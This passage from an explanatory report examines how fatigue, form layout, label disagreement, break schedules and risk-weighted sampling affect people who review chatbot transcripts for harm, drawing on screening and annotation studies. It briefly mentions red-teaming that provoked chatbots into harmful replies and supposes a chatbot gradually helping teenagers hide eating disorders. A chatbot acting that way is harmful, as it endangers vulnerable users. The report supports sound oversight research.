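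The average gap between a tweet's first and last label also varied by batch. It was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. The tweets labelled almost simultaneously therefore probably came mostly from the early batches, when the training was recent. A batch with 82% of its tweets from the top row of the table and 18% from the bottom row would have a κ of 0.92, and one with tweets only from the bottom row would have a κ of 0.65. A change in schedule could explain most of the decline, but so could anything else that changed between March and May.

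Comparing tweets with short and long gaps inside the same batch would help to separate these explanations, but having correct labels to check against would help more. If two of the three students became careless while the third stayed accurate, κ would not show which student to trust, and the majority label would often come from the two careless students.

### Layout and order can change labels too

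A company can change the labels without changing the rules or the people. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets. All five groups worked from the same set of 3,000 tweets and the same definitions, but the share they marked depended on the layout:

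| How the questions appeared | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

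Moving from the first layout to the fourth raised the number of hate-speech labels by a quarter. If a company made this change halfway through the year, its managers might think users had become more hateful or reviewers more alert. Nobody knows which layout gave the most accurate percentage, because the tweets had no agreed correct labels.

Kern and colleagues suggest fatigue as a possible reason why some labels from the second half of the task seemed worse. People who judged offensive language in the second half marked 54.4% of tweets as offensive, compared with 59.0% for those who judged it in the first half. This gap does not appear when the two questions alternate from screen to screen, so fatigue is a plausible cause.

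The hate-speech labels are less convincing as evidence of fatigue. People marked 1.7 percentage points fewer tweets as hate speech when they judged it in the second half, but they also marked 1.4 points fewer when the question came one screen later, which is too soon for anyone to tire. Kern and colleagues describe a larger order effect in an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, where annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. A reviewer who has just decided that a reply is offensive may see less need to call it hateful as well.

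A study of fatigue in transcript reviewers has to keep the screen and the order of questions the same all day. If reviewers always check for threats first and medical misinformation last, a low hit rate on misinformation might be due to its place on the form.

### Disagreement about chatbot conversations

Reviewers also disagree about what counts as harm. The clearest figures for chatbot transcripts come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). Anthropic paid crowd workers to provoke its early chatbots into saying harmful things, then had three other people review each conversation in a random sample of 1,000. The reviewers rated from 0 to 4 how successfully the crowd worker had made the chatbot "say something bad".

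Agreement was low. Fleiss's κ, a version of κ for more than two raters, was 0.32 among the three reviewers and the person who had held the conversation. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, counting 3 and 4 as success. Among the three reviewers alone, κ for the two categories was 0.55.

Ganguli and colleagues did not measure fatigue, so they can't rule it out. But most of the conversations had only one to four turns, and the reviewers had other good reasons to disagree. The researchers deliberately did not define "harmful" for the crowd workers because the idea is complex and subjective. Some conversations also required expert knowledge, such as chemistry. Today's reviewers judge newer chatbots than those of 2022, but they still have to decide whether a fictional threat or a partly correct recipe is harmful.

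Disagreement also depends on what is in the queue. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 for social media posts that the majority of annotators called hateful and 0.13 for the rest. If the share of hateful posts in a queue rose from 10% to 40%, the average score would rise from about 0.17 to 0.28, even if the annotators stayed just as alert.

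A few contested conversations late in the day can make a reviewer's accuracy appear to decline. Researchers need many opinions on each conversation to find out which ones are contested. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes a collection of 1,340 chatbot conversations with more than 2.5 million safety ratings. For 990 of the conversations, 173 people in the United States and India gave an average of 72 answers to each question, according to *SimBench* (2025). In one of them, the user claims to be fine and the chatbot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." The raters had to decide whether this was unsafe for any reason. If half of them say yes, it makes little sense to count a tired reviewer's "no" as a miss.

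But keeping only conversations on which everyone agrees may leave out the cases that develop gradually, where fatigue could do the most damage. A fair test would include these cases, with labels that experts agreed on after careful reading, and report the results for them separately.

### Two large studies that found no loss of accuracy

The evidence that accuracy falls as people do more work is less consistent than the Setswana results suggest. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) examined nine million labels from crowd workers who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. The researchers expected quality to fall over weeks or months of repetitive work. Among people who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers,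 but rose from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking.

These workers could stop whenever they liked, so many may have left before fatigue affected their work. Hata and colleagues measured each person from the first task to the last, often over several weeks, which can hide a decline that occurs every afternoon and disappears overnight. They judged accuracy by the majority vote of other workers. The vote matched the researchers' own judgement in 98.2% of a sample of 1,000, but it cannot reveal mistakes that most workers make. None of the tasks involved a rare target, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence about misses.

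English breast screening provides a much better test. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) studied 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women during their normal work. Screening found cancer in 8,761 women, or 0.82%, and another 2,046 developed symptoms of a cancer within three years. The researchers could therefore count cancers the experts had probably missed as well as those they found.

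The researchers also accounted for how difficult the cases were. In part of the data, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, so one expert's last cases were the other's first. The statistical model adjusted for differences between experts and between screening centres, and for each woman's age and whether she had attended screening before.

The experts read up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, and the share of cancers they missed did not rise. However, they recalled fewer women for further tests, 4.66% at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case, and the time they spent on each case fell from 74 seconds to 55. Their sensitivity (d′) stayed steady while their criterion rose, meaning they became less willing to recall women. Recalls fell in both groups of experts, whichever order they read the cases in, so case order does not explain the change.

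A break of at least 20 minutes partly reversed this caution, and a night away reversed it further. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one centre, also found that readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after an hour's break than in the next ten. Because rest can also lower the criterion for flagging a case, recovery after rest does not by itself show that someone had lost the ability to detect a target.

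The same shift could do more harm elsewhere. In Norway, 148 radiologists read mammograms from 610,104 women. Over the first 100 cases in a sitting, the number of cancers they found fell by 0.2 per 1,000 women, or 5%, while mistaken recalls fell by 10 per 1,000. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that English experts start by recalling so many women that recalling fewer mainly spares those with very faint signs. The Norwegian researchers had no data on missed cancers and could not rule out that radiologists had left difficult cases for later.

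Transcript reviewers might follow either pattern. If they start by flagging almost anything suspicious, becoming more cautious about flagging could reduce false alarms while missing little real harm. If they already need strong evidence before they flag, the same change would make them miss more real harm.

### A test for transcript reviewers

An experiment on transcripts could combine the best features of these studies. Reviewers would first practise until their accuracy levelled off. Each would then review the same kinds of transcripts in a different random order, so a difficult conversation would come early for some and late for others. Each part of the shift would contain the same proportion of harmful transcripts, and the rules and the review screen would stay the same throughout.

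The researchers would spread known-answer items, which experts had already labeled, evenly over the shift. These would have to look like ordinary transcripts, or reviewers might read them more carefully. To test recovery, the researchers would also randomize the time of each reviewer's break. If reviewers chose their own break times, those who felt worst might stop first, and the breaks would seem less useful than they were.

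A statistical model could then separate the possible causes. Let h be +½ for a harmful transcript and −½ for a harmless one, and let t be the number of hours since the last break. In terms of the z scale from signal detection theory,

z(chance of a flag) = −(c + a·t) + (d′ + b·t)·h + reviewer effect + transcript effect

The reviewer effect accounts for people who flag more readily than others all day, and the transcript effect accounts for conversations that look more suspicious to everyone. The researchers would mainly want to know a, the hourly change in the criterion, and b, the hourly change in sensitivity. If reviewers' hits fell from 80% to 60% in four hours only because they became more cautious, as in the earlier example, a would be about 0.15 and b would be zero. If hits fell by the same amount but false alarms stayed at 2%, b would be about −0.15 and a about 0.07. Adding the total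 number of hours worked that day to the model would show whether a break brings a full recovery.

The difficulty is the number of harmful transcripts this takes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

judgements of harmful transcripts in each period. For a fall from 80% to 60%, this is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04, or about 80. At a prevalence of 1%, reviewers would have to read some 8,000 transcripts in each period to meet 80 harmful ones, and 16,000 for a comparison of morning and afternoon. At 29 transcripts of 3,000 words a day, that would keep 55 reviewers busy for two working weeks. A smaller fall, from 80% to 75%, would require about 1,100 harmful transcripts per period and so 110,000 transcripts in all for each.

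The formula treats every judgement as independent. Comparing each reviewer with herself removes stable differences between people and may reduce the number of judgements needed, but if some reviewers tire much faster than others, the study needs more reviewers as well as more transcripts. Several reviewers can read the same conversation, so the researchers would not need 80 different harmful conversations for each period. They would still need a good variety, or the result might depend on a few unusual cases.

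Researchers could make the experiment ten times smaller by raising the prevalence of harmful conversations to 10%. But because of the prevalence effect, the result might not apply to a queue in which harm is rare. This trade-off between size and realism helps explain why there is so little direct evidence on fatigue in transcript review.

Companies could avoid some of the cost by using records of ordinary work, as the breast-screening researchers did. Companies already know who reviewed each transcript and could easily record when. But a national register eventually records many missed cancers, while a company would need someone to reread a large random sample of dismissed conversations to calculate a miss rate for any hour of the day.

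## Rotation, breaks and limits on session length

A company can try to reduce reviewer fatigue by giving reviewers breaks, assigning them other work, moving them to transcripts on another subject, or limiting their daily reviewing hours. These measures address different problems, so the wrong one may cost money without helping reviewers catch more harm.

| Measure | Example | Should help with | Does not change |
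|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Ten minutes away from the screen | Declining attention, general tiredness | Quota, rules, rarity of harm |
| Change of task | An hour of answering users' appeals | Monotony | General tiredness, if the other work is demanding |
| Change of topic | From self-harm to fraud | Distress about one subject | Hours spent reading |
| Cap on hours | No more than four hours of review a day | Tiredness and distress that build up over the day | Any decline in the first half-hour |

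An hour of difficult appeals might refresh a bored reviewer as much as a rest, but it should do little for one who has run out of mental resources. Changing topics can also change the miss rate without affecting fatigue, if harmful conversations are more common or less common in the new queue.

### Tests of breaks

Mackworth's half-hour break fully restored his participants' detection, but more recent tests with X-ray images found no such benefit. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, the experiment with professional baggage screeners described earlier, people who took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes did no better than people who worked for an hour without stopping, though the breaks reduced distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues ran a similar hour-long test in 2019 with novices, some of whom took ten-minute breaks every 20 minutes, some five-minute breaks, and some breaks whenever they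 liked. The three groups performed about equally well.

The professional screeners' ability to recognise dangerous bags had not declined, so breaks had nothing to restore. These results therefore don't show that breaks are useless. Whether a break helps transcript reviewers depends on whether their detection declines.

Researchers have also studied much shorter breaks for crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2013), Rzeszotarski and colleagues proposed adding these breaks to long runs of tasks. Dai and colleagues followed up in *And Now for Something Completely Different* (2015) by interrupting the work with brief entertainment. Workers stayed at the task longer, and their work quality stayed about the same.

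Longer stays are valuable to a company that pays by the item and loses people after a few minutes. They matter less for employees on a fixed shift, who can't leave whenever they like. Longer stays could lower average accuracy if the extra labels come from people who would otherwise have left because they were tired. Quality held steady in Dai's experiments, which suggests that this did not happen, but the tasks did not involve searching for rare harm, so a change in misses could have gone unnoticed.

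### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

EU law limits how long airport baggage screeners can view images without a break. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998*, people who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then spend at least ten minutes without reviewing any. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The regulation sets the same limit for hold baggage.

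The law requires screeners to take a break from viewing images, but they can do other work during it. At a typical checkpoint, screeners rotate between watching the X-ray screen, searching passengers by hand and helping them unload their belongings. Most screeners therefore spend the break on their feet, doing a different task away from the screen. A transcript reviewer who switches to another kind of reading gets a much smaller change.

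The limit also has less research behind it than its precision suggests. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) write in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* that it did not come from studies of X-ray screening. An airport security expert told them it was probably based on laboratory research into vigilance, where performance often drops after about 15 minutes.

Buser and colleagues then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. They randomly assigned screeners either to continue with sessions of about 20 minutes or to work sessions of up to an hour, which they could end early if they felt tired. The analysis covered 41 screeners who completed at least eight sessions each. The researchers measured detection using the airport's software, which inserted pictures of weapons and other threats into X-ray images of real bags.

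Screeners with the longer limit worked for 35 minutes at a time on average and found 85.5% of the inserted threats, compared with 85.7% for the others. Because each group had so few screeners, the true difference could be about four percentage points in either direction. In the long sessions, the hit rate fell over time when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, but it did not fall significantly when they had a low or average number.

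Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez that shows how large this effect can be. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed more than doubled. Screeners who handled fewer images showed no such drop.

The screeners' performance declined only when they were busy, so boredom is an unlikely explanation, and more variety might not have helped them. If transcript reviewers respond in the same way, a company could protect accuracy by lowering the quota instead of shortening the session. The comparison is loose, because a screener decides within 20 seconds and a reviewer may need 15 minutes.

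Tired screeners also worked faster, which a simple depletion theory doesn't predict. Buser and colleagues prefer Joshua Rubinstein's explanation that people unconsciously save effort during a long search. They look at each image more briefly and so report fewer targets, which lowers both hits and false alarms. A reviewer who did this would skim more as the session went on, and her rising output could look like growing skill.

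Screeners in the long sessions could stop when they chose, which many workplaces don't allow, so the data from the last minutes of a session might come mainly from people who still felt alert. This probably affected the results only slightly, since screeners ended just 129 of 1,170 sessions early for reasons of their own. They said the work became difficult after 39 minutes on average and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if other airports can repeat the result.

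The largest study of screeners at work, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), used two years of data from a European airport, covering 1,482 screeners and 642,035 inserted threats. Sessions lasted up to about 20 minutes, within the legal limit. The hit rate still fell slightly over the session, and it fell faster on busy days.

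In the study's statistical model, an average screener's hit rate fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time. If the inserted threats were spread evenly over a 20-minute session, the total decline would be about one point. Halving the session would then raise the average hit rate by only about a quarter of a point, even if screeners recovered fully between sessions.

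The room made at least as much difference. The same screeners sometimes worked at the noisy checkpoint and sometimes in a quiet, office-like room, where they found 1.14 percentage points more of the threats, which meant about 9% fewer misses. Their detection declined over time just as quickly in both places. The airport's system did not record false alarms, so Latscha and colleagues could not tell whether screeners in the quiet room recognised threats better or were more willing to report them when no passengers were waiting.

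Both effects were small compared with the differences between people. Under the same model, a screener one standard deviation below average would find about 80% of the threats at the checkpoint, and a screener one standard deviation above average would find about 92%. No break schedule in these studies made nearly that much difference. If transcript reviewers vary as much, a company could gain more from training and selection than from a stricter timetable.

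### Reading mammograms in reverse order

A very large trial in English breast screening tested a scheduling measure that needs no extra breaks. Two experts read each woman's mammograms, usually in a batch of a few dozen cases. If both read the batch in the same order and become less attentive towards the end, they may miss the same cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore asked whether the second expert should read the batch in reverse order, so that one of them would be fresh for every case.

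Their randomised trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2016, covered almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres. The second expert read half of the batches in the same order as the first expert and the other half in reverse order. The experts detected cancer in 0.87% of women when the order was the same and 0.88% when it was reversed, a difference that chance could easily explain.

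This result shows that reversing the order brings little or no benefit in English breast screening. It is much weaker evidence about whether experts tire. The experts in both halves of the trial read the same number of cases and could take the same breaks, so their total fatigue should have been about the same. The halves differed only in how much the experts' weakest periods overlapped.

A calculation shows how much fatigue such a trial could fail to detect. Suppose each expert misses 20% of the cancers in the first half of her batch and 40% in the second. Their errors are independent, and a cancer is found if either expert spots it. If they read in the same order, both miss 4% of the cancers in the first half (0.2 × 0.2) and 16% in the second (0.4 × 0.4), an average of 10%. If they read in opposite orders, both miss 8% throughout (0.2 × 0.4).

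The pair would then find 92% of cancers instead of 90%, raising the detection rate from 0.87% to about 0.89%. With about 600,000 women in each half of the trial, chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.03 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have failed to notice that an expert's miss rate doubled within every batch.

The later analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, described in the previous section, is stronger evidence against such a decline. Experts grew more cautious between breaks but no worse at recognising cancer. When two people already read every transcript, a reviewing team could have them read in opposite orders with almost no extra work, but the trial gives no reason to expect much benefit.

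### What rotation costs

If a company copied the airport limit and had reviewers alternate 20 minutes of reading with ten minutes of something else, an eight-hour shift would leave 320 minutes for transcripts. A reviewer who takes 12.6 minutes to read a 3,000-word transcript and two minutes to decide could finish about 22 in that time, compared with 29 on a day with an hour of breaks.

If the company keeps the quota at 29 transcripts, the reviewer has only 11 minutes for each, less than an average reader needs to read it. She would be better rested but would have to skim. Breaks can therefore lead to more misses unless the company also lowers the quota. Less working time is lost if reviewers do other useful work between sessions, as airport staff do.

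A fixed limit also interrupts the review of long conversations. An average reader would have to stop twice during a 12,000-word conversation, and might forget early signs of a harm that develops gradually. Handing the rest to a colleague would be worse, because the colleague would have to start from the beginning or judge the ending without having read what came before.

Baggage screeners can stop between bags without losing their place. Reviewers could likewise take their breaks between transcripts and write a short note when a conversation is too long for one session. For eye strain, Buser and colleagues cite American Optometric Association advice to look at something 20 feet away for 20 seconds after every 20 minutes at a screen, which a reviewer could do without losing her place.

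Unlike a rest, a change of topic requires reviewers to recall another set of rules, such as when a fictional threat counts as a real one or which medical claims are dangerous. The students who labelled tweets about a presidential debate seemed to give unreliable labels for roughly the first 25 tweets. They were new to the task, and experienced reviewers should readjust to familiar rules much faster. But if reviewers changed topic daily and read 29 transcripts a day, even five uncertain decisions after each change would be about a sixth of the day's work. Changing weekly would reduce that share, but a reviewer who found a subject upsetting would have to stay with it for longer.

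Rotation also gives each reviewer less experience of any one kind of harm. At a prevalence of 1%, someone who reads 29 transcripts a day for 20 days sees about six harmful ones. If she divides her time equally among four topics, she sees only one or two of each kind in a month. She might never see the less common forms of self-harm advice, for instance, while a specialist would gradually learn to recognise them. Training with known examples could make up for some of this.

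Despite these costs, rotating reviewers between topics might spare them some distress, as mixing in harmless tasks may have done for the raters of DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot. Moderation companies do not appear to have published any measurements of how rotation affects accuracy. Staff well-being is a good reason to introduce it, but companies should not assume that reviewers will also miss fewer problems.

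The evidence that a daily cap would improve accuracy is similarly thin. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, summarised by Buser and colleagues, professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks and had fewer hits and fewer false alarms in the later hours than in the first. A four-hour cap would not prevent that decline. A stronger reason for a cap is that it limits how much disturbing material a person reads, although the moderators surveyed by Gauthier and colleagues did not have clearly worse symptoms when they spent more hours on such material.

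### Assigning work by mood and fatigue

A company could try to send each item to whoever is most alert instead of giving everyone the same breaks. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a University of Coimbra thesis, proposes software that ranks the available annotators for each example by their past accuracy, mood and level of fatigue. The software is meant for active learning, in which a classifier under training selects the examples whose labels would improve it most.

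Mortágua tested the idea on simulated annotators. Their moods changed over the day according to their chronotype, or natural rhythm of sleep and alertness, and fatigue reduced their accuracy by 2% in some runs and 4% in others. The examples they labelled included wine ratings, breast cancer data and pictures of clothing. The software led to fewer labelling errors than a method that used past accuracy alone. The classifiers also improved, but by less.

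The simulation shows that the software can take advantage of differences in annotators' mood and fatigue if it has data on them and their effect on accuracy matches its assumptions. It provides no evidence that real annotators behave this way, because Mortágua built the effect of fatigue into the simulated annotators. She reportedly found no fatigue figures for labelling tasks and assumed that fatigue begins after 50 annotations.

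The time it takes to reach a threshold of 50 items would vary widely between jobs. The students who labelled Setswana tweets at about nine seconds each would reach it in under eight minutes. A reviewer who reads 29 transcripts a day would need nearly two days, with a night's sleep in between. Hours worked since the last rest, or words read, would be a more sensible measure for transcripts, but researchers would first have to find out how either relates to misses.

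The software would also need a measure of how tired reviewers are. If it relies on their own reports, reviewers who are paid by the item have a reason to hide their fatigue, since admitting it would mean less work. If it uses slow reading as a sign of fatigue, it may take transcripts away from the most careful readers. Speeding up is also ambiguous, because it can come from practice or from saving effort.

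Letting reviewers decide when to pause avoids some of these problems. The novices who took breaks whenever they liked performed as well as those on a fixed schedule, and the airport screeners differed widely in how long they wanted to work. Reviewers can only choose freely if their quota leaves time for breaks and their pay doesn't fall when they take one. They may also not notice when they have started to skim, so a company might still limit the length of each session.

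## Sampling, known-answer items and repeated review

Perhaps one transcript in a hundred in a reviewer's queue is harmful, and breaks don't change that. A company can also change the queue so that reviewers read fewer transcripts and find more harmful ones. It can test or train reviewers with known-answer items, which are transcripts it already has the correct labels for, and it can ask several people to read the same conversation. All of these measures change the number of flags, so the company also has to work out how much harm the flags represent.

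### Reading more of the risky transcripts

In a uniform sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection. The results are easy to interpret, but reviewers spend nearly all their time on harmless transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts are harmful, a uniform sample of 500 will contain about five of them.

The company could instead use a classifier's risk score to choose more of the suspicious transcripts. Suppose the classifier rates 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts as risky, including 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If reviewers read 400 risky transcripts and 100 of the other 9,000, they will see about 32 harmful ones for the same amount of work. About 6.4% of the transcripts they read will then be harmful, instead of 1%, which should weaken the prevalence effect, although they will also read more disturbing material.

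The company can't report 6.4% as its harm rate, because it chose risky transcripts on purpose. To recover the true rate, it can count each transcript as many times as the number of transcripts it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. A risky transcript had a 40% chance, so it counts as 2.5 transcripts. One of the others had a chance of 1 in 90, so it counts as 90. Reviewers will find an average of 32 harmful transcripts in the first group and 0.22 in the second, so, if they label everything correctly, the estimate is on average

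(32 × 2.5 + 0.22 × 90) / 10,000 = (80 + 20) / 10,000 = 1%

Researchers can also use separate samples to calculate rates and to find rare cases. *RealCompanion* (2026), an AI model test built from people's real chats, calculates rates from a proportional sample of 1,169 usable messages. Only 40 of these required the chatbot to remember something from earlier, too few for detailed comparisons. The researchers therefore searched 11,581 other messages and added 364 that required memory, but excluded them from every rate. A company could likewise use a small uniform sample to estimate how often harm occurs and a larger, risk-based sample to find harmful conversations.

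### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a weighted system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. It estimates what share of all views went to content that breaks a given policy. Each item receives a weight

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

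where C is the number of views that day and s is the item's risk score. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and risk count. If both are zero, the sample is uniform, and if both are one, an item's chance of selection rises in proportion to its views times its score. The small number ε keeps items with very low scores from dropping out altogether. Content too new to have a score gets a stand-in value, such as the day's median.

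An item's chance of selection on any one draw, p, is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With Y = 1 for an item that breaks the policy and Y = 0 for any other, the estimate is

harm rate = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

with both sums taken over the sampled items. If each chatbot transcript counts once, C is 1 and this is the same kind of calculation as in the example above.

In three policy areas, adding the risk score to sampling by views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. Pinterest keeps the actual harm rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them. The estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that complaints are a poor guide to how much harm users see.

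When Pinterest updates the classifier that produces the scores, its staff calculate the harm rate once with the old scores and once with the new ones, and check that the two estimates agree. A better classifier should make the estimate more precise without raising or lowering it.

Pinterest's system depends on far more labels than human reviewers could supply. It labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy area, mostly with an AI model whose work people check, which lets it detect a relative change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. Reviewing even 10,000 long transcripts a day would take about 345 people, at 29 transcripts each. A company that relies on human reviewers will have to accept less precise estimates or wait longer for them.

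### Harms that the risk score does not pick up

Weighting gives the right answer on average, but any single estimate can be far off. In the example, the 100 low-risk transcripts will include no harmful ones about 80% of the time, and the company would then typically report a harm rate of about 0.8%. If reviewers found one, it would count as 90 and raise the estimate to about 1.7%.

Suppose the 20 harmful transcripts outside the risky group all show the chatbot gradually helping teenagers hide eating disorders, a pattern the classifier does not detect. In four samples out of five, the company would see no sign of the problem. The calculation still accounts for these transcripts, but reviewers would rarely read one.

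Reading more low-risk transcripts reduces this risk. The table shows three ways to divide 500 readings. The standard error is roughly how far a typical estimate will be from the true rate of 1%.

| Risky transcripts read | Other transcripts read | Harmful transcripts among them, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 (uniform sample) | About 450 | 5 | 0.43 |
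| 400 | 100 | 32 | 0.43 |
| 250 | 250 | 21 | 0.30 |

Concentrating on risky transcripts gives reviewers six times as many harmful ones as a uniform sample, but in this example it doesn't make the estimated harm rate any more precise. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the other 9,000 transcripts, of which reviewers read very few. With an equal split, reviewers would see about a third fewer harmful transcripts, but the estimate would be more precise.

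The weights also make the sample less useful for questions unrelated to risk, such as how many users write in Spanish. Pinterest tracks this with an effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the split of 400 and 100 it is about 123, so those 500 transcripts would be about as informative on such questions as 123 chosen uniformly at random.

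When targets are rare, an estimate from uniform sampling may depend on a handful of cases. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares sampling methods on collections of comments and conversations that people had already labelled in full, so the researchers knew the true answers. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With uniform sampling, the intervals contained it less than 90% of the time in 47 of the combinations tested. This happened in 12 combinations when the researchers divided the material into groups and sampled more from the larger and more varied ones, and in nine when they used half uniform sampling and half sampling that favoured comments the labelling software was unsure about.

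Mixing in uniform sampling is a sensible safeguard for transcripts too. If the company chose 250 of the 500 transcripts for review uniformly, every conversation would have at least a 2.5% chance of selection, so no transcript could count for more than 40 conversations. Reviewers should also get the uniformly sampled transcripts and the others in random order, without labels, or they may skim the ones that the classifier considered safe.

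### Test items in baggage screening

Airports have long used known-answer items. Threat image projection, the software in the airport studies described earlier, inserts pictures of threats into X-ray images of real bags. This makes targets more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely receive, and lets the airport calculate each person's hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

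The hit rate is meaningful only if the added threats look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to judge 600 images with added threats. After a correction for the extra missed images in the sample, the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others were in places no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

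Screeners at that airport found 88% of the added threats, and they would probably find a smaller share of real ones. The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since people who do well on the added images also tend to do well on a certification test.

Bomb-making instructions pasted into a chat about soup would have the same problem as the gun on the purse. It would be better to use complete, real conversations that experts have already labelled. Some airports use complete stored images of bags in a similar way, but only where screeners can't see the actual bag and notice the difference. This restriction isn't needed for transcript reviewers, because they never see the user. But they might recognise a conversation they have read before, or hear about it from a colleague, so the company would need a steady supply of new ones.

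Collecting enough results on each reviewer takes time. Someone who reads 29 transcripts a day, including three known harmful ones, will see about 60 known harmful transcripts in a month of 20 working days. If she flags 80% of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. The company could notice a drop to 60% but would probably overlook a drop to 75%. To compare hours of the day, it would have to combine many reviewers' results. It would also need known harmless transcripts to measure false alarms.

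### Do test items help people find real targets?

Known-answer items can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. In one version, the researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and showed students where the T had been after each extra display. With the extra displays mixed in, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

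In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all of the extra displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this result, as the extra displays drew people's eyes to shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often but didn't make them inspect more items. A further experiment suggested that the displays helped by making targets seem more common, rather than through feedback alone.

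If test items only help reviewers notice the kinds of harm they contain, items about violent threats won't help them notice dangerous medical advice. A company would then need known examples of every important kind of harm, including harm that develops gradually. Examples are hardest to find for new kinds of harm, which reviewers are also most likely to miss.

The extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Raising the share of harmful conversations in a review queue that much would require mostly harmful test items, and the company would have to set aside time to read them. The evidence from medical images is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

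The mix of test items also matters, because feedback after every item can strengthen the prevalence effect. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, such feedback increased the shift in the criterion by almost one standard deviation. Feedback on test items that are nearly all harmless could therefore make reviewers more reluctant to flag.

### Balanced feedback and probability answers

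In Study 2, Epping and colleagues tested whether a different mix of feedback items would reduce misses in paid labelling work. The 290 participants did the same blood-cell task as the students in Study 1, but on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes. A third of the pictures were known-answer items with feedback. The rest were to be labelled, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells.

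The researchers formed four groups of 67 to 75 people by varying the share of feedback items that were cancerous (20% or 50%) and how participants answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability of cancer). Scores on the feedback items determined who won prizes of up to $30.

When 20% of the feedback items were cancerous, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on roughly 10% to 15% of the others. When 50% were cancerous, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms, although the pictures to be labelled were no different. The balanced feedback therefore made people more willing to report cancer. With it, 30% of all the pictures they saw were cancerous, instead of 20%.

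The probability answers allowed a further correction called recalibration. Someone who says "30%" whenever the true chance is 60% is wrong in a consistent way, so researchers can estimate the error from known-answer items and undo it. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

where p is the original probability and f(p) is the corrected one. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of cancer. The number α makes judgements more or less extreme, and β shifts them all up or down. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, for instance, the correction triples the odds. An answer of 30% then becomes 56%, which is enough to label the cell cancerous at a cutoff of 50%, while an answer of 5% becomes only 14%.

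The researchers applied the formula to each participant's answers and then, separately, to the averages of nine participants. The results with feedback items at 20% were:

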